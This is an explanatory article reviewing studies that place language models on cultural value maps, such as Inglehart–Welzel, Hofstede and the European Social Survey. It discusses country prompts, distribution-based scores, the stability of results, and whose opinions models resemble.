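1. Take people's answers to the map's ten questions from the combined World Values Survey and European Values Study. Tao and colleagues had 393,536 responses from 112 countries and territories, and kept the 107 with valid answers to every question.
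2. Put the answers on a common scale and run a principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, on the individual responses. This supplies the weights for the two axes. A fixed formula then stretches and shifts the scores to match the published map.
3. Average the scores of each country's respondents to get the country's point.
4. Ask the model the same ten questions, after telling it that it is "an average human being" responding to a survey. Repeat this with nine other wordings, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen".
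5. Convert the model's answers with the same scale, weights and formula, average the ten results, and measure the straight-line distance to each country's point.

For example, if the human answers on homosexuality had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3.3, a model's answer of 10 would become (10 − 4) / 3.3, or +1.8, before weighting.

GPT-4o's point was 0.20 units from Finland's, 0.21 from Andorra's and 0.45 from the Netherlands'. The most distant countries were Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). All five models leaned towards self-expression values but varied on the axis from traditional to secular values. Tao and colleagues suggest that the English prompts, the training text or the American developers' values could explain the lean towards self-expression.

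The two axes capture 39% of the variation in individuals' answers to these ten questions, compared with more than 70% of the variation among country averages in Inglehart and Welzel's own analysis. The map therefore omits most of the differences between individuals, and two people at the same point can have given quite different answers.

The points for models and countries also summarise different things. Finland's point averages the answers of many people who disagree, while GPT-4o's point averages its answers to ten versions of one request, with the model set to return its most likely answer each time.

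### Results for newer models

In mid-2026, *The Economist* put World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models and placed them on the map. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, nearly all landed in the secular, progressive part, and some were further along than Sweden. The exception was Talkie, a model trained only on texts published before 1931. Its answers were much more conservative, though still less traditional than the prevailing values in some Latin American and African countries. Talkie's position suggests that training text matters a great deal, but one unusual model isn't enough to separate the effect of the text from that of later training.

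A model positioned beyond Sweden on the map is less extreme than it sounds. Country averages combine permissive and restrictive people, so they span a much narrower range than individual scores do. If Swedes' scores are roughly symmetrical around their average, about half of Swedes also score beyond it. A model that gives the same answer every time can score anywhere an individual can, including where no country's average falls.

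Two other studies from 2026 used the map's ten questions. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' procedure with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused to answer so many questions that they could not be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all fell in the self-expression half.

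Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus against 40 countries. Their version of the map has a smaller scale, on which the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. When the question mentioned only "a population of adults", the models were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' true positions. A fixed point at the centre of the map would have been closer. (Naming a country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24.)

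The country closest to a model can change with the questionnaire. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models the 24 questions, many of them about work, that are used to score Hofstede's dimensions. They averaged 50 responses per model and, for each of six countries, added up the differences between the model's and the country's scores on six dimensions.

| Model | Nearest of the six countries | Total difference |
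|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | United States | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 | Iran | 68 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 87 |
| GPT-4 | Iran | 89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | United States | 97 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 114 |

The eighth model, Mistral Large, was not close to any of the six. The two DeepSeek models come from a Chinese company, but they resembled China less than any other country.

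GPT-4's results are the hardest to reconcile. On the Inglehart–Welzel map it was closest to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand, and furthest from Jordan. In Luther and Brown's six-country comparison, which used Hofstede's questions, it was closest to Iran and reasonably close to every other country except the United States. The six countries did not include Australia or Iceland, but that doesn't explain why the United States came last. A more probable explanation is that a model can give permissive answers about sex and religion without answering as Americans do about bosses and job security.

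### Two countries with the same average

Most of these scores compare averages, which can be the same for a divided country and a united one. Suppose that in country P half the people answer 2 on a ten-point scale and half answer 9, while in country Q half answer 5 and half answer 6. Both countries average 5.5, so a model that answers 5.5 matches both averages, but it is 3.5 points from every person in P and only 0.5 from every person in Q.

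A score that compares distributions, such as the earth mover's distance, would show the difference. This distance is the average number of points that answers have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The table gives it for four invented models.

| Model's answers | Distance from the average of P or Q | Earth mover's distance, P | Earth mover's distance, Q | Average distance to a person in P | Average distance to a person in Q |
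|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 or 6, equally often | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 or 9, equally often | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Always 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The first three models match the averages exactly, but only the third reproduces the split in P, and only the second reproduces the near-agreement in Q.

The Jensen–Shannon distance used for GlobalOpinionQA also separates P from Q, but it ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a country answers 2, a model that always answers 3 and one that always answers 10 both have a similarity of zero. Their earth mover's distances are 1 and 8. *AI political opinions differ from most Americans*, a summary of research on American survey data, describes a score based on the earth mover's distance, on which 1 is a perfect match. An early OpenAI model scored 0.791 against the American population.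 The average demographic group scored 0.949 and the most divergent one 0.865, so every group was more like Americans as a whole than the model was.

No fixed answer can represent both halves of P. An answer of 2 is exactly right for half the people and seven points off for the rest, which averages to a distance of 3.5, and every answer between 2 and 9 has the same average. Matching the distribution does not bring a model closer to individuals either. The model that alternates between 2 and 9 has a perfect distribution score, but someone in P who asks it once has an even chance of hearing the opposite of their own view. To do better, a model would have to know which half the person belongs to or say that the country is divided.

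The question about homosexuality is a real example. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, GPT-4o and three other models consistently answered 10. A model that answers 6 or 7, close to the American average, would score better on a measure based on averages, but a model that answers 10 agrees with about four times as many Americans.

Some researchers collect a distribution and then reduce it to a single number. Daryani and colleagues asked models to state how a population's answers would be distributed. This method is well suited to capturing disagreement, but the map requires one number per question, so they used the mean. A model that correctly described P as split would get the same coordinate as one that described everyone there as moderate. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces survey questions with concrete scenarios and converts the probability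 of an answer into a point on the survey's scale. A probability of 50% becomes 5.5 on a ten-point scale, so an even split between two opposite answers counts as a moderate opinion.

### What the average does well

P is an extreme case, and for most questions the average is a better guide to a country's people than it is in this example. If the total variance is 1 and differences between countries account for 10% of it, the mean squared distance to a country's people depends on the starting point as follows.

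| Starting point | Calculation | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own average | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The world average | 0.9 + 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A random other country's average | 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 | 1.1 |
| A random compatriot | 0.9 + 0.9 | 1.8 |

The third row includes the gap between a country and the world average twice, once for each country, and the last row includes individual variation twice.

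By this measure, a model that matches the national average is twice as close to the country's people as a citizen picked at random is. The average is therefore a better choice than a random citizen's answers if someone has to choose one set of answers for the whole country.

Most of this advantage comes from using an average, whichever country it belongs to. Using the world average instead of a random compatriot cuts the squared distance by 0.8, and using the national average cuts it by only another 0.1. Even another country's average is much closer than a random compatriot. The advantage also depends on squaring the distances, which gives large errors extra weight. In P, the average and a random compatriot are equally far away if distances are not squared.

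National averages matter more on the questions that divide countries most. For sexuality, where the country share is 31%, the four distances are 0.69, 1.0, 1.31 and 1.38, so another country's average is almost as far from a person as a random compatriot is. Because the map's ten questions include homosexuality, abortion and the importance of God, a model in the wrong part of the map can be seriously out of line with a country's people.

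GPT-4o's distance from individual people can be roughly estimated. If individuals' scores on each axis have a standard deviation of 1 before the final rescaling, as is usual in this kind of analysis, the formula gives them standard deviations of 1.81 on one axis and 1.61 on the other. Assuming a country share of 30%, which is on the high side, people are typically about 2.0 units from their own country's point, measured as the root-mean-square distance. GPT-4o is 0.20 units from Finland's point, but it would be about 2.0 units from a typical Finn and about 4.6 from a typical Jordanian. Its near-perfect match with Finland therefore doesn't mean that it is close to individual Finns, but its mismatch with Jordan is large even compared with the disagreement among Jordanians.

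### Objections to the country as a unit

Durmus and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that averaging answers within a country "elides" the considerable variation in opinion there, and they call it a simplifying assumption. They later say it is unclear what to do when people within a country disagree.

Their method loses less than this admission implies, because averaging people's choices on a multiple-choice question gives the share who chose each answer, which preserves their disagreement. But it loses the connections between people's answers to different questions. Suppose half a country answers 2 to both of two questions and the other half answers 9 to both. A model that picks 2 or 9 at random for each question matches both distributions, but half of its pairs of answers combine a 2 with a 9, which nobody in the country does.

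A broader critique comes from anthropology. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 test sets for language models and identified six recurring faults. Two of them concern the nation:

- Using the nation as a proxy for culture. Six of the test sets do this. SeaExam, for example, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as a marker of "Middle Eastern culture".
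- Assuming that members of a culture agree. Six test sets, mostly about morality, take the majority's judgment as the correct answer and treat dissent as noise.

AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that nations are political constructions shaped by colonisation and migration, and that disagreement is a basic feature of cultural life. They would keep the nation as a category but treat it as "one layer among many", alongside local, diasporic and transnational ties. They recommend that test sets record where people disagree. They say that instructing a model to adopt a national perspective, as Tao and colleagues do, can reduce Western bias in most countries but still relies on the assumption that surveys and prompts can capture a culture.

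Survey evidence supports the objection that people within a nation disagree more strongly than the objection that the nation is the wrong unit. Even on sexuality, 69% of the variance is within countries, so a majority answer often leaves out many people. But when researchers compare averages, regions mostly group by nation, and so do many ethnic groups. The two examples above also combine the wrong nations, and separate national averages would correct them. A researcher who wants a single group average can reasonably choose the nation, but it is a mistake to treat that average as something the nation's members agree on.

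### Whether the scores are stable

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) questioned whether models have a national position to measure. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer versions have since replaced all five.

One study tested whether models' answers depend on the question format, using 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with answers from 15 countries. Each question had four options, rescaled from 0 to 1. The study reversed the order of the options and, separately, asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114.

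This benchmark is demanding because country averages are close together. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a model that moved one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions would exceed the benchmark. A shift of that size might not matter for a large disagreement, such as one between "agree strongly" and "disagree", but it matters a great deal for deciding which country a model resembles.

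Khan and colleagues also tested values less directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked models which version they preferred. They used 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. Requiring the model to explain its choice barely changed its preferences on power distance (effect size 0.015) but changed them greatly on long-term orientation (0.77). Preferences also changed with the number of points on the rating scale and with the model's assigned role. Some of this variation is reasonable, since a hiring manager and a job applicant could prefer different letters, but the number of points on a scale shouldn't affect the values it measures.

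In another test, GPT-4o was asked to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another. Without a neutral option, its answers ranked some nationalities above others. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

They then tested whether results on some cultural dimensions extend to others. They divided 65 countries among the five models and told each model to answer Hofstede's 24 questions as a typical person from each of its countries. A clustering algorithm grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions and on every smaller set of them. Groups based on only a few dimensions matched the six-dimension groups little better than chance, but agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 is perfect, when most of the dimensions were included.

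Some of that rise is automatic, because a set of five dimensions already contains five of the full six. More importantly, the human data showed the same pattern, so it is not peculiar to language models. A country's scores on one or two dimensions are a poor guide to its scores on the rest. This is a reason to distrust any general claim that a model is "aligned with Japan" when the evidence covers a handful of questions. It would also lead one to expect shifts like GPT-4's move from Australia to Iran.

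Nguyen and Ahmad measured how unstable models' positions on the map are. For each model and question, they added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between 30 wordings of the instructions, and compared the sum with the spread among the models' average answers. The sum was larger than the spread for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one small model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 map units, but moved another by only 0.11.

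The 42% ratio depends on what Nguyen and Ahmad call the "cultural signal", which is how much models differ from each other, not how much countries do. If every model gave nearly the same answer, small variations in wording would produce a high ratio even if the models were all clearly closer to Sweden than to Jordan. The ratio is therefore a good test of whether models differ from each other, but a weaker test of whether they differ from most countries.

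Khan and colleagues say that their work doesn't show such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid". The most consistent finding is that models lean towards self-expression values. This lean appears in Tao and colleagues' five models, in nearly all of *The Economist*'s 25 and in all ten that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map. Friendly and combative instructions, on average, pushed models further in that direction. But these studies use the same short set of questions, and results from Hofstede's questionnaire are more mixed.

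Rankings of the nearest countries are much less reliable. When Nguyen and Ahmad measured GPT-4o again, its point was about 0.45 units from the reference position they took from Tao and colleagues. A shift of that size could easily reorder Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands, whose distances from the model had differed by at most 0.25, but it is far too small to bring the model near Jordan.

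## Models told to answer as a country's citizen

A country prompt is an instruction to a language model to answer as a person, or the average person, from a named country. Researchers use these prompts to correct a model's lean towards Western values, and some have proposed using the answers in place of human respondents. Correcting the lean only requires the average answer to be right, but replacing respondents also requires the answers to vary about as much as real people's do.

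*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) tests both requirements. Durmus and colleagues, who created GlobalOpinionQA, had remarked that it is unclear what to do when people within a country disagree. Pothugunta and Lalor respond by measuring the disagreement with cultural consensus theory, a method that anthropologists introduced in 1986.

### Cultural consensus theory

An anthropologist who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious may not know what people there believe. Cultural consensus theory infers the shared beliefs from the pattern of agreement, on the assumption that those who know them best will agree most with everyone else. Pothugunta and Lalor's version has three steps:

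1. Correlate each respondent's answers with every other respondent's, across all the questions on a topic. The result is an agreement matrix.
2. Find the matrix's first factor, the single pattern that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. The percentage it explains measures consensus. Each person's weight on it is their "cultural competence", which is how closely their answers follow the shared pattern.
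3. Average the answers to each question, with more weight for more competent respondents. This gives the consensus answer.

In the invented example below, three people estimate how many members of four groups are corrupt, from 1 (none) to 4 (all).

| | Officials | Executives | Journalists | Doctors | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Person B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.56 |
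| Person C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Weighted average | 3.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | |
| Consensus answer | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

A's answers correlate at 0.8 with B's and with C's, while B's and C's correlate at 0.6 with each other. The first factor explains 82% of the variation, and A has the most weight in it because A's answers correlate most strongly with the others.

"Competence" is a misleading word when applied to values, because disagreeing with most Germans about divorce isn't ignorance. Pothugunta and Lalor themselves warn that a high score only means closeness to the majority.

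The consensus measure can also be high when a country is divided. Suppose half of a country answers four questions 4, 3, 2, 1 and the other half answers 1, 2, 3, 4. The two halves' answers have a perfect negative correlation, so the first factor explains 100% of the variation. In the original theory, negative weights would reveal the split. Pothugunta and Lalor use the absolute value of each weight, which hides the split and makes the weighted average 2.5 on every question, an answer nobody gave. Few topics divide a country so neatly.

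### Model answers for ten countries

Pothugunta and Lalor applied the method to 146 questions in 12 topics from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, how someone from each of ten countries would answer. They worded the request six ways, which gave 60 sets of model answers per country. Five of the countries are ethnically homogeneous (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five are diverse (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States).

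In the table, "match" is the percentage of questions on which the models and the human respondents had the same consensus answer after rounding. "Extra agreement" is the percentage of variation that the first factor explains among the models minus the percentage it explains among the human respondents.

| Topic | Match, homogeneous countries | Match, diverse countries | Extra agreement, homogeneous | Extra agreement, diverse |
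|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 80% | 100% | +18 points | +17 points |
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +12 | +23 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +15 | +20 |
| Economic values | 32% | 28% | +8 | +14 |
| Ethical values | 50% | 34% | −22 | −10 |
| Well-being | 36% | 44% | −31 | −3 |

On religion and corruption, the models usually gave the human consensus answer, but their answers varied less than people's. On science and economic values, their answers also varied less than people's, but mostly differed from the human consensus. On well-being in the homogeneous countries, their answers varied more than the population's and usually differed from its consensus. Ethical values showed a similar pattern in both groups of countries.

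Pothugunta and Lalor also analysed models and people together. People had the highest average competence on five topics, including migration and social trust, but some models scored higher than people on other topics. This is unsurprising, because a model that gave a country's average answers would agree with the country's people more closely than they agree with each other.

Some of the contrast between topics may come from the answer scales. The corruption questions have four possible answers and the science questions have ten, so a random guess matches 25% of the time on corruption and 10% on science. Near misses are also more common on a longer scale. If the human average is 7.4 and the models' is 7.6, they round to 7 and 8 and count as a complete mismatch.

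The five well-being questions that Pothugunta and Lalor list ask how often respondents or their families went without food, medicine, a cash income or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. These questions are more about living conditions than values. In rich countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, most people presumably answer "never" to nearly all of them, so the strong human consensus there may reflect prosperity rather than culture.

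### Sixty estimates of one answer

The extra agreement among models is hard to interpret because each of the 60 sets of answers estimates the same thing, how someone from the country would answer, rather than simulating a different citizen. Sixty forecasts of tomorrow's temperature in Athens will also agree more closely than the temperatures on 60 different days, even if every forecaster knows how much the temperature varies.

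Pothugunta and Lalor also set the models' temperature to 0, which makes a model return its most likely answer. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 60% and "disagree" 40% will then answer "agree" every time. If models know a country well, the design makes them agree with each other more than its people do. But models can differ on which answer is typical, and they agreed less than people did on ethical values and well-being.

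The small number of questions also affects the consensus measure. With five questions, the first factor always explains at least 25% of the variation, even if everyone answers at random. By chance alone, it tends to explain a few percentage points more in a group of 60 than in a sample of a thousand or more. This effect of sample size could account for some of the smaller differences, but not for a difference of 20 points.

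Ethnic diversity is a poor stand-in for diversity of values. Pothugunta and Lalor classify countries by ethnic fractionalisation, the probability that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups. It ranges from 0.01 in Japan to 0.66 in Peru. Germany scores 0.17, so they classify it as a single culture, although it scored about 0.96 out of 1 on Magun and colleagues' index of diversity in value types.

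The study also gives little evidence that models behave differently in homogeneous and diverse countries. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 12 differences in matching was statistically significant, even for migration, where the models matched 65% of answers in homogeneous countries and 25% in diverse ones. Of the 12 differences in extra agreement, only the one for well-being was significant at the 5% level. Income could explain that result just as well as ethnicity, since the diverse group includes Colombia, Mexico and Peru, where hardship is more common than in Japan or Germany.

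### Forecasts and role play

The wording of a country prompt can matter as much as the country it names. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, using seven languages and 13 countries. They compared four versions of each question:

- the question alone, in a language of the country
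- the same question after a statement that the user is from the country
- an instruction to answer as if the model were from the country
- a request to forecast how someone from the country would answer

They measured the distance between the model's single answer and the country's answer distribution on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly with the earth mover's distance. The table shows how much closer each version brought the models' answers to the country's, compared with the plain English question. Negative figures mean the answers moved further away.

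| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User's country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Role play | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Forecast | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Forecasting worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of mentioning the country had about the same effect. Gemini's result is less certain because the model gave usable answers to only 79% of the forecasting questions.

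The gains look small next to GPT-5.4's starting distance of 0.34, but no single answer can bring the distance to zero when people disagree. The average American answer on homosexuality, for example, has a distance of about 0.33 from Americans' individual answers. If 60% of a country says yes to a yes/no question, answering "yes" gives the lowest possible distance, 0.4, which is only 0.2 lower than answering "no". A model could therefore predict every country's typical answer perfectly and still have a large distance from people's individual answers.

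Forecasting helped most in countries whose values differ clearly from those of the English-speaking world. Jordan had the largest gain for three of the four models, and Egypt, India and China also ranked high. For GPT-5.4, the gain was only 0.010 in Great Britain and 0.025 in the United States, while Qwen's forecasts for both countries were worse than its plain answers in English. This is partly because a model that already answers much like British respondents has little room to improve.

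The results by topic suggest that the models rely on broad impressions of countries. GPT-5.4 improved most on religion and science (0.187). It correctly placed the Arab countries well above the world average in religiosity and China, Canada and Great Britain well below it. It was much less accurate on trust in institutions, where it greatly overestimated Indians' trust and missed the unusually high trust among people in China. A general idea that Jordanians are religious is enough to improve many answers, but not an answer about confidence in the courts.

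### Country labels and languages

Models' answers for neighbouring countries can become more alike when the questions are in those countries' own language. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested 26 models on 864 survey questions about the Middle East and North Africa. The models' answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries were identical on 46.5% of questions when asked in English and 66.5% when asked in Arabic.

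Identical answers can be correct. If most people in all 14 countries say that family is very important, a model that predicts the typical answer should give the same one for every country. But the populations and questions were the same in both languages, so the increase of 20 percentage points must come from the models. When the prompt asked about the average person, the standard deviation among the Arabic-speaking countries was also about a third lower in Arabic than in English.

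The direction of the effect can depend on the topic. In a study of moral judgments in different languages, Vicario and colleagues found that a model's answers on personal and bioethical questions clustered around the values of rich Western countries, while its answers on political violence became more spread out.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) separates the effects of language and nationality in requests for advice. The study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept a marriage arranged by one's family. The prompts were in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

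In the local languages, adding the sentence about nationality lowered the average rating from 3.94 to 3.74. The drop was larger for Mexico (4.05 to 3.52) and China (3.95 to 3.50), while the ratings for Brazil and Germany rose slightly. Even with the sentence, the advice was on the individualist side of the scale for every country except India.

Language had a less consistent effect. When the prompt stated the user's nationality, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. It did not significantly change GPT-5.4's advice. Switching to the local language is therefore not a reliable way to bring a model's advice closer to local values.

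Jeripity Venkata also reports that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local values. The gap was largest in Nigeria (1.85) and reversed in Japan (−0.43). These figures are doubtful because the study seems to compare the advice with the wrong survey questions. It uses question 75 for women's careers and question 45 for divorce, but in Wedgwood and colleagues' list of questions from the same survey wave, these concern trust in institutions and traditional authority, respectively. The comparisons between versions of a prompt don't depend on these survey questions.

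### Moral values in 48 countries

Country prompts can move answers in the right direction and still leave large errors. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, the psychologist Aliah Zewail and three colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answer a questionnaire on six moral values as the average person from each of 48 countries. The questionnaire measures care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to their contribution), loyalty, authority and purity on a scale from 1 to 5. One item is about whether people should treat the body as a temple.

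Compared with answers from 90,802 people, the models' answers tended to overestimate how much people value care and underestimate how much they value purity. The models also overestimated how strongly people in the United States, Canada and Australia endorse moral values overall, and underestimated this for Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass, and the results reveal a key blind spot*, reports that the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

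This is compatible with the large gains that Wedgwood and colleagues found for Jordan and Egypt. They measured how far a prompt moved a model towards a country, while Zewail and colleagues measured the error that remained. A model can improve most for the countries it starts furthest from and still be less accurate for them than for others.

In a follow-up with 4,666 people in nine countries, both people and models answered in local languages. The models still underestimated non-Western moral values, so translation doesn't explain the errors. Response styles might explain some of them. If Nigerians tend to choose high numbers, a model that doesn't reproduce this habit will seem to underestimate their moral concern. This would affect the overall level of the scores more than the difference between care and purity scores.

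The human sample has limits too. Participants answered online, and the researchers adjusted the data for age and sex but, according to Dolan, not for education. If Moroccans who complete online surveys care less about purity than other Moroccans do, the models' true error is even larger. The three OpenAI models are also old. The researchers wrote in the Argentine newspaper La Nación that it was still unclear whether newer models make the same errors, or whether the errors appear outside questionnaires.

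### Typical answers and realistic disagreement

Better forecasts would correct these errors in the average, but they wouldn't make a model's answers vary as a population's do. The two aims can conflict. Suppose 60% of a country says yes to a question and 40% says no. A model that always answers "yes" has an average distance of 0.40 from the country's people. A model that answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time reproduces the population exactly, but its average distance is

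0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

A score for single answers, such as the one Wedgwood and colleagues use, is therefore higher for the model that always gives the majority answer. A researcher who used that model to simulate a survey of 1,000 people would get 1,000 yes answers.

Zahraei and colleagues found a similar conflict in real models. Asking models how an average person from a country would answer brought their answers closer to the country's mean but narrowed the spread. The answers' Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human distribution rose slightly, from 0.435 to 0.451.

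A forecast of the typical answer is enough for some purposes, such as checking whether a health leaflet is likely to offend most of its readers, but it doesn't show how many people would object. Zewail argues in the University of Massachusetts Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models, because the models don't capture human diversity. Pothugunta and Lalor's results support this for the kind of prompt they used. On most topics, a researcher who treated the 60 sets of answers as respondents would overestimate how much a country's people agree.

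Asking a model what percentage of a population would choose each answer, as Daryani and colleagues did, removes the conflict on any one question. But it doesn't show which answers the same person would tend to give together, which a researcher would need to know to simulate individual respondents.

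## Country against social position in Europe

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice don't tell it which country's people to imitate, so it also matters whose values its ordinary answers resemble. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared the answers of ten commercial models with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. Country explained at least as much of the variation in people's closeness to a model as 15 measures of social position combined, but country and social position together left most of that variation unexplained.

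### Income and ideology in the United States

Earlier research on social groups covered a single country. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from Pew surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the answers with those of 60 American groups. (The summary of American survey data mentioned earlier describes this research.) For each question, the score is

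score = 1 − earth mover's distance / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answer options. The score is 0 if the model is at one end of the scale and everyone in the group is at the other.

The table gives average scores for two OpenAI models. Davinci was trained only to predict internet text, while text-davinci-003 was trained further using people's ratings of its answers.

| Group | Davinci | Text-davinci-003 |
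|---|---|---|
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

Davinci's answers were closer to those of poor Americans, while text-davinci-003's were closer to those of rich Americans. But text-davinci-003 was further from both groups than davinci was, and it ended up closer to the rich only because their similarity score fell less. The scores fell partly because text-davinci-003 typically gave a single answer a probability above 99%, which lowers the score for any group whose members disagree with each other.

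Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's later models resemble the raters OpenAI had described, who were mostly young and had college degrees. People aged 65 or over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers had low scores with all nine models. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually raised its score for that group, but by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained.

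The lean towards richer people may depend on the method. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports scores for five newer models that stated how each group's answers would be distributed. On a scale up to 100, the models averaged 83.8 for Americans with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000 and 82.3 for those with $100,000 or more. However, a model could describe a group's answers well without giving similar answers itself.

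### An alignment score for each person

Wightman and colleagues selected 47 questions from Round 11 (2023–2024) of the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. Twenty-one are Schwartz's portraits, and the rest concern subjects such as trust, climate change, gender equality and gay rights. Three of the climate questions had three test wordings each, for a total of 53 wordings.

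The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model received every wording 20 times, in English and without a country prompt, and the analysis used its most frequent answer. The main analysis leaves out eight wordings for which at least one model never gave a usable answer. One of the eight asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment.

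A person's alignment score with a model on one question is

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

One question asks whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values children should learn, from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly). If a model answers 5, a person who answers 4 scores 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. A person who answers 1 disagrees with the model as much as possible but still scores 1 − 4/5, or 0.2. The lowest possible score is 0.17 on a six-point scale and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 10. A person's overall score is the average over all the questions.

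The models' average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. This gap is larger than it looks, because a model that picked answers at random would average about 0.67 if people's answers were spread evenly over each scale. Six of the ten models scored between 0.58 and 0.61. The portraits may be partly responsible for these low scores, since the model has to rate how much a described person is "like you", which is an odd question for a language model.

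Answers near the middle also raise a model's score. A model that chose the exact middle of every scale would score at least 0.54 with every person in the survey. Wightman and colleagues conclude that the absolute scores mean little. When they resampled the models' answers, the scores shifted noticeably, but the differences between groups of people stayed much the same.

### Who is closest to the models

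Wightman and colleagues compared groups by subtracting each model's overall average from its average for each group, then averaging these differences over the ten models. The table lists some of the gaps between groups.

| Groups compared | Gap in alignment score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria, the highest and lowest countries | 0.0896 |
| Protestants and the least aligned denominations (Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians) | 0.051 |
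| Highest and lowest levels of felt household income | 0.0385 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 |

On a six-point scale, the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is about half a point per question, and the gap for household income is about a quarter of a point.

Richer people, more educated people and white-collar workers were closer to the models, as were less religious people and those interested in politics. Muslims had the lowest score of any social group, 0.035 below average. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the questions on gay rights and gender equality may explain the results for religion, because most models either supported equal rights or refused to answer.

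The models were not always closer to more privileged people. People on farms or in the countryside were closer to the models than people in big cities. Those who spent the least time online and those who spent the most both scored above average. The pattern for age varied by model.

Country produced a wider gap than any social variable, but this comparison favours country because 30 countries give more chances of an extreme value at either end than a few levels of income do.

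Disagreement within a group can also lower its score, even if its average answer stays the same. Jackson and Medvedev found that Swedes agree with each other more than people in most countries do, so part of Sweden's lead could come from this agreement.

Wightman and colleagues also checked whether some groups simply prefer the ends of the scale. They scored an imaginary model that always chose the middle. Its scores differed between social groups, but not in a way that could explain the main pattern.

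### Giving every country the same social composition

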